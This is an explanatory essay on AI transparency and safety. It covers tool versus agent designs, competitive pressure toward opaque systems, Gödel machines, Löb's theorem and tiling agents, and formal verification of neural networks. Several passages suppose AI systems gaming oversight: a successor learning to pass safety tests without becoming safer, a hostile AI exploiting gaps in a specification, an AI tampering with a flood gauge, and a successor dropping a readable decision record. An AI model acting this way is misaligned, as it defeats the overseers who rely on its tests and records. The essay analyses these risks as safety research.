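Resistance to manipulation is harder to reconcile with openness. Bostrom and Yudkowsky describe a machine that scans airline luggage for bombs. A smuggler might find a shape that, placed next to a pistol, stops the machine from recognizing it. With a copy of the program, he could test a million shapes at home instead of taking each one to an airport and risking arrest.

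Rudin doubts that secrecy is generally a good defense. She argues that if people can cheat a rating once they know how it works, it was probably badly designed. A good credit score should rise only when someone becomes a better borrower, so publishing the rules would encourage people to pay their debts. Her argument works when following the rules brings about what they are meant to measure. It does not work for the scanner, because using a shape that hides a pistol does not make the flight safer.

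The scanner's owner could show the program only to a few trusted inspectors. This would hide the details from smugglers, but also from honest outsiders who might have found the shape before the smugglers did. With a self-improving AI, inspectors may also have to hide some of their tests from the system itself, because a successor trained on those tests could learn to pass them without becoming any safer.

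### Who gains from secrecy

Rudin distinguishes black boxes that are too complicated for anyone to understand from those whose owners keep them secret. She thinks COMPAS is only the second kind. Experts designed it from surveys, and its documentation suggests that people could interpret it if the company published it. Making it transparent would require no new science, but the company would lose a trade secret. Rudin sees no clear way to make money from a list of three rules that anyone can copy.

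The company that sells a secret system may also suffer little harm when the system fails. Rudin points out that a prisoner could spend extra years in jail because of a typing error in a complicated risk score, while the company that made the score is unaffected.

Officials who use an AI system may have their own reasons to prefer an opaque one. Bostrom and Yudkowsky imagine a bureaucrat who can override an AI but will take the blame if the override goes wrong. She would much rather let the AI decide and blame it for any bad result. With an opaque system, she can say she had no reason to doubt the decision, but she loses that excuse if she can see that the system ignored an important fact. The public benefits from transparency, but she might not choose to buy a transparent system.

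Rudin proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, no organization should use a black box when an equally accurate readable model exists. A funder could pay the readable model's creator a lump sum and release the model to the public. Her weaker proposal would require anyone introducing a black box to report how accurate readable methods are at the same task.

The stronger rule would not restrict today's leading language models, because no readable model performs as well. The weaker rule could still be useful, since it would require developers to try readable methods and publish the difference in performance. At present, outsiders can't easily tell whether a company's system is closed because openness would make it worse or because openness would help competitors. Even invited inspectors may be unable to share what they learn, as METR found when Anthropic redacted much of its evidence.

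### An AI that advises and does not act

People could also keep control by limiting what an AI does with its conclusions. Holden Karnofsky (2012), then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed this in a criticism of the Singularity Institute. He did not trust the plan to give a very powerful AI a Friendly goal and let it act. He thought the chance of disaster would be above 90% even if 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the theory behind the goal, because nobody would have tested it by experiment.

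He wanted builders to make "tools" instead of "agents". Both begin by calculating which action would score highest on some measure, given the data they have. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool shows it to a person, along with its likely results and some alternatives. Google Maps, for example, scores many routes and shows the best one, and the driver can ask for another or ignore it.

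Karnofsky argued that a tool would give people "transparent views" into its reasoning and would have no reason to mislead them, because it would not be trying to bring anything about. People could also use it to study goals they were considering giving an agent. He thought a tool could even take part in self-improvement, in a process that stopped after a set number of rounds and produced a better tool.

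Yudkowsky replied later that year that displaying a plan is much harder than it sounds. If Deep Blue recommends moving a pawn and someone asks why, the full answer is a tree of billions of possible move sequences. If a tool recommends a DNA sequence because it will produce a protein that cures cancer, people may be unable to check even that the protein will fold as predicted, so they would have to take the recommendation on trust.

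If its builders then require the tool to choose plans that people can understand, the person's reaction becomes part of what the tool optimizes. In an example Yudkowsky borrowed from a reader, someone asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the tool answers that he will certainly die of it soon. He kills himself in despair, which gets rid of the disease at no cost. He fully understood the answer, and the tool had no goal of deceiving or harming him.

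Yudkowsky accepted that a tool might still be the best design. He argued that building one safely would require much the same expertise as building a safe agent. He also disputed Karnofsky's claim that software normally works as a tool, pointing out that a car adjusts its fuel mixture without the driver approving each change.

In the comments on Karnofsky's post, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a system administrator said he routinely writes programs that answer a question, and when one proves reliable, he lets it act with as little human input as possible. He described this as a natural progression, though his programs still surprised him even after long experience.

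Language models support part of each side's argument. As Karnofsky expected, choosing an action is often separate from carrying it out. The same model can suggest a command in a chat window or run it on a computer, depending on the software around it. But this separation also makes it easy to turn a tool into an agent, and people do so because they want the work done.

Karnofsky's proposal is weakest when applied to self-improvement. If a tool goes through 50 rounds of improvement before anyone looks at it, something has made 50 changes without a person's approval. A person could approve each change, but that takes time. If an AI proposed 1,000 changes a day and each took ten minutes to review, the reviews would take about 167 hours a day, or 21 people working eight hours each. A company that skipped the reviews would save the reviewers' wages and could make the changes sooner. The research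 behind Drexler's separate AI services would face the same pressure to skip reviews.

### Why competitors may both choose opacity

Suppose two developers compete for business worth 100 points, and each can build an open system or an opaque one. If they make the same choice, they split the business equally. If only one builds an opaque system, that developer works faster and takes 80 points. But each opaque system makes a serious accident more likely, which lowers each developer's expected total by 20 points. The table shows what each ends up with.

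| | B is open | B is opaque |
|---|---|---|
| **A is open** | A 50, B 50 | A 0, B 60 |
| **A is opaque** | A 60, B 0 | A 10, B 10 |

If B is open, A gets 60 points by being opaque and 50 by being open. If B is opaque, A gets 10 by being opaque and nothing by being open. So A does better by being opaque whatever B does, and the same is true for B. They end up with 10 points each, although they would each get 50 if both were open. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

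In his 2012 post, Karnofsky thought that a programmer who launched an agent to get ahead in a race for power would be ignoring ordinary caution out of greed, and would be unlikely to use any theory of Friendliness either. He therefore favored security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents. But a developer in the table may fully understand the danger, without being greedy or careless, and still choose opacity because it would be left with nothing if it alone stayed open.

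The result depends on how much business a developer gains by being opaque. If the only opaque developer took 65 points of business instead of 80, it would have 45 after the expected damage, less than the 50 it would get by staying open. Against an opaque competitor, a developer would get 15 by staying open and 10 by becoming opaque too. Both would then choose openness without any agreement. With these numbers, this happens whenever the only opaque developer's share would be below 70, so research that reduces the competitive disadvantage of readable systems could lead developers to choose openness.

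A penalty could have the same effect. In the original table, a fine of more than 10 points for building an opaque system would make openness the better choice in every case. The developers could also promise each other to stay open, but each would need a way to check that the other was not secretly building an opaque system.

Real developers may also decide to accept a disadvantage alone. Anthropic waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve future AI. For a company that replaced its best model every 140 days, that wait would take up a tenth of the time before each model was replaced, and competitors that did not wait could use those days to catch up. The wait gives people time to inspect a new model, but it does not make the model easier to read.

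## Can a system prove that its successor is safe?

People may not have time to review every change that a self-improving AI proposes. The AI could instead attach a mathematical proof of safety to each one, and a simple program could check the proof far faster than a person could read the change. Yudkowsky suggested something close to this in 2006. But later work found that a system acting only on proofs cannot easily prove that it should trust a successor built the same way.

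### Chips that nobody can patch

Yudkowsky (2006), in a draft chapter for Bostrom and Cirkovic's book, took computer chips as his model. A manufacturer cannot patch a chip with 155 million transistors after selling it, so engineers prove beforehand that the design is correct. A person chooses the next lemma (an intermediate result), a complicated program searches for a formal proof of it, and a much simpler program checks every step.

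People and programs share the work of proving because finding a proof is much harder than checking one. Suppose a proof has 20 steps, with 10 possible moves at each. Checking it takes 20 steps, but a program that looks for it by trying every sequence of moves may have to go through 10^20 of them. If a person supplies the results that should hold after steps 5, 10 and 15, the program can instead do four searches of at most 100,000 sequences each, or 400,000 in all.

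Yudkowsky wrote that a formal proof of ten billion steps is just as reliable as one of ten steps, but that people cannot reliably check the longer one by eye. A reader who misjudged only one step in a million would make about 10,000 mistakes. He thought an advanced AI might be able to invent large changes to its own code and then verify them with extreme reliability, which would be one way to keep its goals stable through a great many changes.

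Some people object that nobody can prove what a program will do. A theorem related to the halting problem does rule out any method that works for every possible program, even for deciding whether a program multiplies correctly. Yudkowsky answered that engineers don't need such a method, because they choose designs they understand. Civil engineers likewise need only one bridge that they can show will hold 30 tons, and don't have to calculate the exact weight at which it would collapse.

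The comparison with chips is also weaker because nobody has defined a safe AI as exactly as engineers can define multiplication. In addition, a chip does not contain the program that proved it correct, whereas an AI that can rewrite all of its code can rewrite its own prover.

### The Gödel machine

In *Gödel Machines*, Jürgen Schmidhuber (2003) designed a program that may rewrite any part of itself, including its prover, once it has proved that the rewrite is worthwhile. He named it after Kurt Gödel, who showed how statements of arithmetic can refer to themselves.

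The machine starts with an ordinary program for acting in the world and a second program that searches for proofs. Its builders also give it axioms, which are statements that its proofs can assume. These describe the hardware, the resources each action uses, what the builders know about the environment, the machine's starting code, and a utility function, such as its expected total reward over the rest of its lifetime. The machine can hold a full description of its own code without circularity because a program can contain instructions for printing itself.

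The proof searcher keeps producing pairs, each made up of a possible rewrite and an attempted proof. Only six instructions can alter the proof, and none of them can add an invalid step. The machine carries out the rewrite when the proof ends in a statement of this form:

expected utility of switching now > expected utility of keeping the present code.

A system that keeps its present code also keeps searching, so the comparison covers every better rewrite that the searcher might find later. Suppose a robot has 1,000 hours left and earns one point an hour. A rewrite that takes 10 hours to install would raise its earnings to 1.2 points an hour but delete the proof searcher. If the robot kept its present code, the searcher would find another rewrite after 100 hours, which would also take 10 hours to install but raise earnings to 1.5 points an hour.

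| What the robot does | Total points |
|---|---|
| Never changes | 1,000 |
| Installs the first rewrite and loses its searcher | 1,188 |
| Waits for the second rewrite | 1,435 |
| Installs a version of the first that keeps the searcher, then the second | 1,443 |

The first rewrite is better than never changing, but it fails the machine's test because waiting is better still, while the version that keeps the searcher passes. Schmidhuber concludes that if the machine's axioms are consistent, every change it makes is the best available by its own utility function. He adds that a proof in favor of one change also covers the later changes that follow from it.

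A change can still remove the requirement for proof. *2006* (2007), Schmidhuber's overview of the history of AI, says that even rewrites that destroy the proof searcher can be optimal. That may be fine if the utility function is right, but an inspector who approved the machine because it requires a proof for every change might later find a version that no longer does.

### Why such proofs are hard to find

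The simplest way to look for a proof is to try all possible proofs in order of length, but the time this takes grows exponentially with the length of the proof. Schmidhuber's machine initially uses a better method, which tries short programs that generate proofs and halves a program's share of the search time for each extra bit in its length. The whole search then takes at most a fixed multiple of the time the fastest suitable program would need.

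The fixed multiple can be enormous. For a 100-bit program, which holds about as much information as a dozen typed characters, it is roughly 2^100, or 10^30. A computer performing a billion billion operations a second would need about 40,000 years for each step the program takes. Schmidhuber points out that the machine can replace its searcher with a faster one, but it must first find a proof that the replacement is worthwhile.

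Some proofs are easy. If a change doubles the speed of one part of the searcher and takes almost no time to install, the machine may be able to prove that making the change has higher utility than not making it, without calculating either utility. But Gödel proved that any consistent system of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. The machine must ignore a useful change if the statement that it is useful is one of these, or if the proof is too long for the machine's memory or remaining running time.

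Most changes that people care about probably fall in between, and for these the axioms about the environment matter most. An AI that advises a hospital would need axioms that imply patients will do better after the change. Schmidhuber says that builders can formalize any assumption about the environment, since otherwise scientists could not write papers about it. But a formal assumption can still be false, and cautious assumptions may be too weak to prove anything useful.

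He was not much troubled by these limits. He wrote that if no proof exists that a change is useful, people cannot do much either. People can still test the change, though, and the later Darwin Gödel Machine uses tests instead of proof.

### Löb's theorem and the successor that reasons the same way

In 2013 Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described a difficulty that even a machine with unlimited time would face. They studied "tiling" agents, which approve the construction of agents very similar to themselves, so that the design repeats like tiles on a floor. They refined the work at two MIRI workshops with others, including the researcher Paul Christiano, according to *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, the post that announced their paper.

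Imagine an AI that controls the gates of a dam and opens one only after proving, in a formal system T, that doing so is safe. It is considering whether to hand the dam over to a faster successor that follows the same rule. The successor will face floods that the parent has never analyzed, so the parent cannot go through its decisions in advance. It would like to reason as follows:

1. The successor will take an action only if T proves that the action is safe.
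2. If T proves that an action is safe, the action is safe.
3. Therefore every action the successor takes will be safe.

The parent can establish the first line by reading the successor's code. The second line seems harmless, since the parent relies on T for all its own decisions. To trust whatever the successor might prove, the parent needs the second line in a general form: for every statement P, if P is provable in T, then P is true.

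The logician Martin Löb published a theorem in 1955 that prevents T from supplying this. It applies to any formal system that includes basic arithmetic and can describe its own proofs in the usual way. Write T ⊢ P for "P has a proof in T", and □P for the same claim expressed as a statement inside T. Then

if T ⊢ (□P → P), then T ⊢ P.

In words, T can prove "if P is provable, P is true" only when T can prove P itself.

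The argument uses a sentence L, constructed by Gödel's method, that means "if L is provable, then P". Suppose T proves □P → P.

1. If L is provable, then so is "if L is provable, then P", because that is what L means.
2. If L is provable, then T can also prove that L is provable, by checking the proof.
3. Putting these together, if L is provable, P is provable. T can carry out this reasoning itself.
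4. T proves that if P is provable, P is true. So T proves that if L is provable, then P.
5. That last statement is L, so T has proved L.
6. T can check this proof, so it proves that L is provable. By step 4, it proves P.

If T contains the general principle the parent wants, the theorem applies to every P, including "0 = 1" and "opening all the gates during a flood is safe". T then proves every statement and its opposite, so a proof in T no longer shows that a statement is true. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* calls the agent's inability to trust its successors in this way the Löbian obstacle.

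Despite Löb's theorem, if the successor presents a finished proof that opening gate 3 is safe, the parent can check it and agree. The difficulty concerns proofs that nobody has found yet. Since checking a proof is much faster than searching for one, the parent could stay in place and check every proof before the successor acts, but then the successor could never replace it.

Requiring a proof for every change would block successors that make their own decisions by proof in T, which is the design the parent was meant to pass on. The rule is therefore a problem even for a designer who accepts losing some safe changes that have no proof.

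The Gödel machine has the same problem, though less obviously. Schmidhuber's optimality theorem assumes that the machine's axioms are consistent. A person can assume this from outside, but Gödel showed that the machine cannot prove it from those axioms unless they are inconsistent. The machine may still be able to approve a faster copy of one of its parts by proving that the copy gives the same outputs sooner. It has more trouble approving a successor that will search for its own proofs and act on them.

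### Using a weaker system each time

A stronger system can include an axiom that a weaker system's theorems are true. Let T₁ be a system T₀ with the added axiom that whatever T₀ proves is true, let T₂ extend T₁ in the same way, and so on. Löb's theorem does not rule this out, because no system in the series has such an axiom about itself. A parent that reasons in T₃ can therefore approve a successor that reasons in T₂.

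| Version | Reasons in | Can trust proofs in |
|---|---|---|
| Parent | T₃ | T₂, T₁ and T₀ |
| First successor | T₂ | T₁ and T₀ |
| Second successor | T₁ | T₀ |
| Third successor | T₀ | None of these |

The third successor cannot approve a fourth by this method. The builders could start with T₁,₀₀₀,₀₀₀, but an AI that changed itself once a second would use up a million levels in less than 12 days. They could also start with a system that trusts every numbered system, but its first successor would still have to use one particular numbered system, and each later successor would have to use a lower-numbered one.

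A designer could avoid running out in practice by choosing a starting number so large that no AI would ever reach the end. But each version would still have to accept weaker mathematics than the one before, only because it came later. People who hope an AI will improve itself presumably don't want every improvement to weaken its ability to reason.

### Partial remedies

One remedy in the 2013 paper lets every version use the same system. It adds a whole number, κ, whose value no version knows. If the system proves a claim about κ, and κ is greater than 0, an agent may conclude the same claim about κ − 1. The rule does not let the agent conclude the claim about κ itself, and this slight weakening prevents Löb's theorem from applying.

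For the dam, the parent tries to prove that nothing will go wrong for κ days. It can check today's action directly. Starting tomorrow, the successor will act only if it proves that nothing will go wrong for κ days, which lets the parent conclude that nothing will go wrong for the κ − 1 days after today. Together with today, that makes κ days, so the parent can approve the successor. The successor can approve its own successor in the same way.

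A person outside the system can see that the argument works for any value of κ, so the dam stays safe for any length of time. The agent itself can prove safety only for κ days, and the method gives no reason why it should accept a guarantee whose length it does not know. The paper offered only a crude extension to agents that reason with probabilities, and it left open how such an agent should decide whether to modify itself.

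In 2015, Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares of MIRI studied the wider problem of how an agent can reason reliably about a successor that is better at reasoning. They called it "Vingean reflection", after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who wrote about the difficulty of predicting minds more intelligent than one's own. They used formal logic as a simplified model of very reliable reasoning, but did not predict that advanced AI would work by proofs.

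*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant and colleagues, 2016), also from MIRI, uses probability instead of certainty. Its method assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. For example, before it has had time to calculate the trillionth decimal digit of π, the method should come to give each possible digit about a 10% chance. Each probability works like the price of a bet that pays one dollar if the statement is true. The method sets prices so that no trader with a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

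The method learns to trust its own later probabilities. Roughly, if it learns that in a year it will give a statement a probability above 80%, it will give that statement at least 80% now. This resembles the trust a parent needs in its successor, and it causes no contradiction.

But the method is far too slow to use, and its guarantees hold only in the long run, so it could be badly wrong on any given day. It also has no goals and takes no actions. A parent might have good reason to trust a successor's probabilities but not how the successor will act on them.

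### Results for agents that weigh probabilities

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) starts from Stuart Armstrong's 2013 point that Löb's theorem is about proof and does not apply to an agent that reasons with probabilities. Armstrong did not show that such an agent would approve its successors, so Demski, Hsia and Rapoport tried to find conditions under which it would.

They define an agent as trusting a later version of itself if it does not want to modify that version when given the chance. A set of properties tiles if each version with those properties trusts the next.

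Their first result concerns an agent that chooses its whole policy at once, meaning its response to every situation it could face. They assume that the world rewards only outward behavior. Suppose that under one policy a robot rewires itself with a soldering iron and then acts differently, and that under another it only pretends to use the iron and then acts in the same new way. Both policies earn the same reward, so the robot never gains by really rewiring itself.

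The proof is correct but avoids the hard part, which is trusting a later decision-maker, because the agent makes every decision at the start. No powerful system could work this way. Even with only 300 possible situations and two actions in each, an agent would have to compare 2^300 policies, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

A more realistic agent chooses one action at a time, and it can fail to coordinate with itself. Demski and colleagues describe an agent that must press a red or a green button, forgets its choice, and then must choose again. It earns $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there is a 90% chance that it chooses red the other time, red is worth $4.50 on average and green only $1. It therefore chooses red both times and earns $5 instead of $10, which would give it a reason to modify itself.

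Their second result therefore assumes that the agent never falls into this kind of trap. They call it "a bold and unjustifiable assumption" that the agent believes its own decisions are good, and they replace this with narrower assumptions, including one about how well the agent expects its later choices to turn out. Daily Alignment's *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, an undated working note, examines what happens if that expectation is slightly wrong. It finds that the error passes into the final result without growing, but that this does not guarantee that the agent will tile.

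Demski and colleagues present their theorems as sketches and say that such work has a long way to go before it can offer much practical advice. Still, because of their work, the Löbian obstacle no longer looks like a barrier to every kind of self-trust. There is not yet a realistic account of when an agent that can be wrong should trust its successor.

### Whether proof is the right standard

Today's AI systems do not need a formal proof before they act, so Löb's theorem does not directly limit what they do. Researchers studied proof because it is the clearest case of highly reliable reasoning, and a problem that appears there might also appear, less visibly, in systems that reason loosely. That is a fair reason to study the problem, but it does not show that trained systems will face this obstacle, and Armstrong's point suggests that many may not.

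People also trust one another without proof. A client who knows less tax law than her accountant cannot predict his advice or prove that his reasoning is sound. She relies on his training, his record, and his ability to explain himself when she asks. If this is enough for people, perhaps an AI could trust its successor in the same way.

The defenders reply that people have never relied on ordinary judgment through millions of changes to their own minds. An accountant who makes one serious mistake in 1,000 decisions may be excellent at his job, but a system that kept changing itself with that error rate would probably soon pick up a lasting fault. Someone who could edit her own brain with only ordinary judgment to guide her would be wise to stop after a few edits.

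That reply supports a demand for very high confidence, but it does not show that only formal proof can provide it. A client can also dismiss the accountant, ask for a second opinion, or pay a fine and correct the mistake next year. Proof does not provide these protections, but it becomes more valuable as they disappear.

Even a perfect proof covers only the system it describes. *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, another supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of a computer's memory. Someone might prove from the circuit diagram that a program cannot change memory cell 2. But in an attack called rowhammer, the program repeatedly changes the neighboring cells, 1 and 3, and the electrical disturbance alters cell 2 without the program ever writing to it. The proof about the diagram was correct, but real transistors do not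 behave exactly like the ones in the diagram.

A narrower specification can reduce this risk. A proof that a program never writes to cell 2 is still useful if engineers also protect the memory against electrical disturbance. *Provably safe systems* (2023) discusses this more limited use of proof, in which even an AI that nobody understands would have to supply a safety proof for each action it recommends.

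### MIRI's change of direction

In the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a proof that a superintelligent AI will be good is probably impossible even in principle, and that demanding one would probably not be worth it. They approve of taking justified risks, but they argue that building such an AI with present knowledge would probably lead to disaster, and that one can call for a halt without demanding that every small chance of harm be ruled out.

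This is much less hopeful than the passage about chips, but the two are compatible. In 2006 Yudkowsky suggested that proof could help an AI keep its goals while it changed its code, but he did not claim that it could guarantee what would happen in the world.

In January 2024, MIRI announced that it would prioritize policy and public communication over technical research, mainly because it thought research on making AI safe was very unlikely to succeed in time. MIRI was judging the pace of the whole field. It did not find that the problem of trusting a successor is unsolvable, and its decision is not evidence that the problem is unimportant.

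### Checking how a successor reasons

Deep Blue's programmers had good reason to expect it to win, although they could not predict its moves. Demski and colleagues credit Yudkowsky and Herreshoff with a "Vingean Principle" that applies the same idea to successor systems. Under this principle, a system must be able to trust its successor even when it cannot predict what the successor will do, so that trust has to rest on more general facts about how the successor works.

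An inspector at the dam could therefore ask what criteria the successor uses for safety, what evidence it requires before opening a gate, and whether any path through its code lets it act without that evidence. She would also want to know whether it would apply the same standards when designing its own successor. She would learn little by asking which gates it will open on a particular day next spring.

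Unlike the parent, people who have good grounds to believe that whatever T proves is true can reason in the stronger system T₁ and conclude that any successor that acts only on proofs in T will take only actions that are safe as T defines safety. They can do this for a thousand successors without weakening either system, because they reason in T₁ each time. An AI reviewer that also has to approve its own replacement loses this advantage.

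Even if a successor's goals are approved, the next inspector may be unable to read its reasoning. Demski and colleagues point out that a desirable property is unlikely to persist by itself, and that every property used to argue that it will persist must persist too. A successor might protect the town below the dam as carefully as its parent did and still replace a readable record of its decisions with a faster one that nobody can follow. If people want to keep a readable record, they have to require each version to preserve it.

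For the AI at the dam, the rule "act only on a proof" might be a few lines of code that an inspector could read in an afternoon. A trained neural network's standard of evidence, if it has a consistent one, is somewhere in its weights, and an inspector would have to find it before she could prove anything about it.

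## Formal verification of trained systems

Even if inspectors cannot find a neural network's standard of evidence in its weights, they can still prove simpler things about it, such as that its output never exceeds some limit. So far, such proofs are possible only for small networks or narrow claims. Some researchers therefore want AI to write ordinary programs and plans that come with their own proofs.

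### What a proof about a network can establish

Suppose a bank uses a tiny neural network to set the extra interest it charges on large loans. The input *x* is the size of the loan in years of the applicant's income, from 0 to 2. Two neurons process it:

A = max(0, *x*)

B = max(0, *x* − 1)

The network's output is A − B, in percentage points. The bank wants to prove that this never exceeds 1.5.

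The bank could test some loans. The output is 0.5 at *x* = 0.5 and 1 at *x* = 1.7, but however many loans the bank tests, it will leave sizes in between untested.

A quick way to cover them all is to bound each neuron separately. A lies between 0 and 2, and B between 0 and 1, so A − B lies between −1 and 2. These bounds are correct, but they don't prove the limit of 1.5 because the upper bound combines the largest A with the smallest B. These never occur together, since A reaches 2 only when *x* is 2, and B is then 1.

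Splitting the range solves the problem. When *x* is between 0 and 1, B is 0, so the output is *x*, which is at most 1. When *x* is between 1 and 2, the output is *x* − (*x* − 1), which is 1. The extra interest therefore never exceeds 1 point for any loan in the range.

Splitting takes much more computation in larger networks. Each neuron of this kind is either off or on, so 50 of them can have up to 2^50 combinations, about a thousand trillion. Verification tools try to settle most cases with quick bounds and split only when necessary. Researchers compare these tools in a yearly competition. In 2025, eight teams took part on 25 sets of problems (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The 2026 contest, held in Lisbon, again compared the tools' speed and the size of problem they could handle (Ladner, Kaulen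 and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

Many proofs about neural networks cover only inputs close to one example. A proof might show that no slight change to one photograph of a stop sign will change the network's answer, but it does not cover other photographs of stop signs.

### How understanding a network shortens the proof

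In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) wanted proofs of a model's performance that cover every input. They trained 151 small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. The networks were right 99.92% of the time on average.

The simplest proof is to run a network on all 64^4 (about 16.8 million) possible sequences. This takes roughly 140 trillion arithmetic operations, and each extra number in the sequence would multiply the count of sequences by 64.

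To find shorter proofs, the group worked out one network's method from its weights, then confirmed that the other networks used the same one. The network copies its inputs to its output, giving a number n about 3.4 times as much weight as n − 1, so the largest input usually dominates and the order of the inputs hardly matters.

The group could then prove that a network's answers to simple sequences determine its answers to more complicated ones. To show that the network is right about 10, 25, 50, 40, they needed to check only sequences with the same largest and last numbers and at most three different values, such as 10, 10, 50, 40 and 25, 25, 50, 40. This reduced the work by a factor of about four million. It also weakened the guarantee, because they had to assume the worst case for each detail the proof left out.

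| Proof | What it uses from the study of the network | Operations | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check every sequence | Nothing | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only simple sequences | How the main parts combine, and that order hardly matters | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Avoid checking even the simple sequences one by one | The whole explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |

The last guarantee falls to 34.9% without a technique that corrects the error in the bank's quick bound. Bounding two parts separately can combine their worst cases even when no single input produces both.

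The group tried 102 proof strategies and found that shorter proofs generally required more understanding. Among proofs of similar length, those based on a more faithful explanation gave stronger guarantees. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore treats such proofs as a way to judge explanations. An explanation that sounds plausible but leaves out what produces the answers will give a poor guarantee.

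Small unexplained errors are a serious obstacle to proving guarantees about a network. Suppose 10,000 parts of a network each add an unexplained error of one unit, up or down. If the errors are independent, most cancel out, and the total is typically about 100. Unless the cancellation can be proved, however, the guarantee has to allow for the worst case, which is 10,000. When Gross and colleagues simplified several parts of their network separately, the worst case was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, and the guarantee became worthless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up.

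Their networks had only one layer and lacked a component that ordinary language models have. Later researchers extended the method to networks that do modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock, and some related operations. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) says the method is hard to use on larger models mainly because people have written the proofs by hand. It proposes building the proofs automatically from features that interpretability tools find in a network.

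### Proofs about language models

According to *BEAVER* (2025), researchers generally consider it infeasible to verify a large language model with a method that never wrongly declares it safe. The paper presents a verifier that bounds the probability of a harmful response. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, so its possible responses form a tree. The verifier follows the most probable branches first, adding up the probabilities of acceptable and harmful responses. If it has found 90% acceptable and 2% harmful so far, the true chance of harm is between 2% and 10%. More computation narrows that range. The probabilities depend on the prompt, so a result for one prompt does not apply to others.

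*BlockCert* (2025) tries to bound the error in a simplified description of a whole model, TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion weights. It extracts a description of each block of the model and measures how far that description differs from the original. A computer-checked theorem combines these errors into a bound for the whole model. However, the errors are measured on a set of test prompts, and the theorem assumes that no block magnifies small errors too much, which *BlockCert* could not prove for all inputs. The computer check confirms that the bound follows from the assumptions, but the evidence for those assumptions comes partly from testing. The paper explicitly claims no guarantee for every input.

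In October 2026, *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) still treated the verification of language models as a future goal. Nobody appears to have proved that a leading model satisfies a useful safety property for all inputs.

### Letting an untrusted AI supply the proof

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro accept that language models are probably too messy to verify. In *Provably safe systems*, they propose that AI should instead write ordinary code together with a proof that the code meets a specification. Secure hardware would run the code only after checking the proof. Their rule is that "AI is allowed to write the code and proof, but not the proof-checker." Code that comes with such a proof is called proof-carrying code, an idea from George Necula's 1998 thesis.

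Anyone can check every row, column and box of a completed sudoku without knowing how the solver found the answer or whether the solver is honest. Likewise, a proof checker tests whether each step is valid without considering why the AI chose it, so a proof that passes is equally good whether the AI that wrote it is hostile or friendly.

Tegmark and Omohundro mention a proof checker that is 300 lines long. Without an AI's help, people could write a program that short much more easily than they could write tools for searching a flight recorder.

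A proof covers only what the specification requires. Suppose a bank asks an AI for a program that sorts loan applications by date, and specifies only that the resulting list must be in order. A program that deletes every application meets this specification, because an empty list is in order. To rule this out, the bank also has to require that the list contain the same applications as before. An AI could find such a gap by accident, and a hostile one would look for it.

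Tegmark and Omohundro still want to use neural networks to discover methods, which AI would then rewrite as ordinary code. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes a network that had learned to add. An automated tool turned its method into a Python program, and the researchers proved that the program adds any numbers correctly, including numbers the network never saw in training.

The two men expect no loss of performance from translating a network's knowledge into code, since they think neural networks are special in how they learn, not in how they run. That may be true of addition, but a language model's knowledge might not fit into code that anyone can verify. They also admit that an AI able to put all its knowledge into code might have to be as capable as a person, and that by then it could be too late. Another AI might do the translation earlier.

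They also argue that proof is the only reliable route. A computer has finitely many states, they reason, so if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it. But, as with the Gödel machine, a proof can exist and still be far too long to find.

### A specification, a model of the world and a verifier

A proof about code does not by itself show what will happen when the code runs a dam or a hospital. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, set out a broader program to deal with this. Omohundro and Tegmark are among the authors. A guaranteed safe AI system, as they define it, has a quantitative safety guarantee that rests on three parts:

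- **A safety specification** describes mathematically which effects are acceptable. For an AI that controls a dam, it might require that the chance of the river rising above four meters in the town this year stay below 1 in 10,000.
- **A world model** describes how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. At the dam, it would cover rainfall, the reservoir, and how water moves down the valley.
- **A verifier** shows that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right.

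Without a world model, the owners of a dam could prove that the AI controlling its gates never opens one more than halfway, but they could not prove that the town downstream won't flood.

The guarantee need not be absolute. The authors rank verifiers from those that offer no guarantee, through various kinds of testing, to those that give a firm upper limit on the probability of failure. The top level also requires a proof short enough for people to read, though the authors add that this is unnecessary when the proof is formal, because people can rely on a small checker instead.

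The AI itself can remain a black box, but the authors say the world model should ideally be understandable, because people have to trust it. They rank a world model that experts have fully audited above a trained black-box simulator.

An unreliable world model weakens the guarantee over time. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a proof that covers *n* steps guarantees that the real system will meet the specification with probability at least (1 − ε)^*n*. For a dam model with a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong on any day, this lower bound is about 90% over 1,000 days and 37% over 10,000.

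### Writing down what counts as harm

Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on facts about the person and the world, and people disagree about borderline cases. Builders could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful. To verify that, they would need a reliable way to find out what it believes, so they would still have to inspect the network.

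A simpler measure can also fail once an AI aims for it. If the dam's specification mentions only the reading on a gauge in the town, the AI could satisfy the specification by sending the water into a neighboring valley, or by tampering with the gauge if it can.

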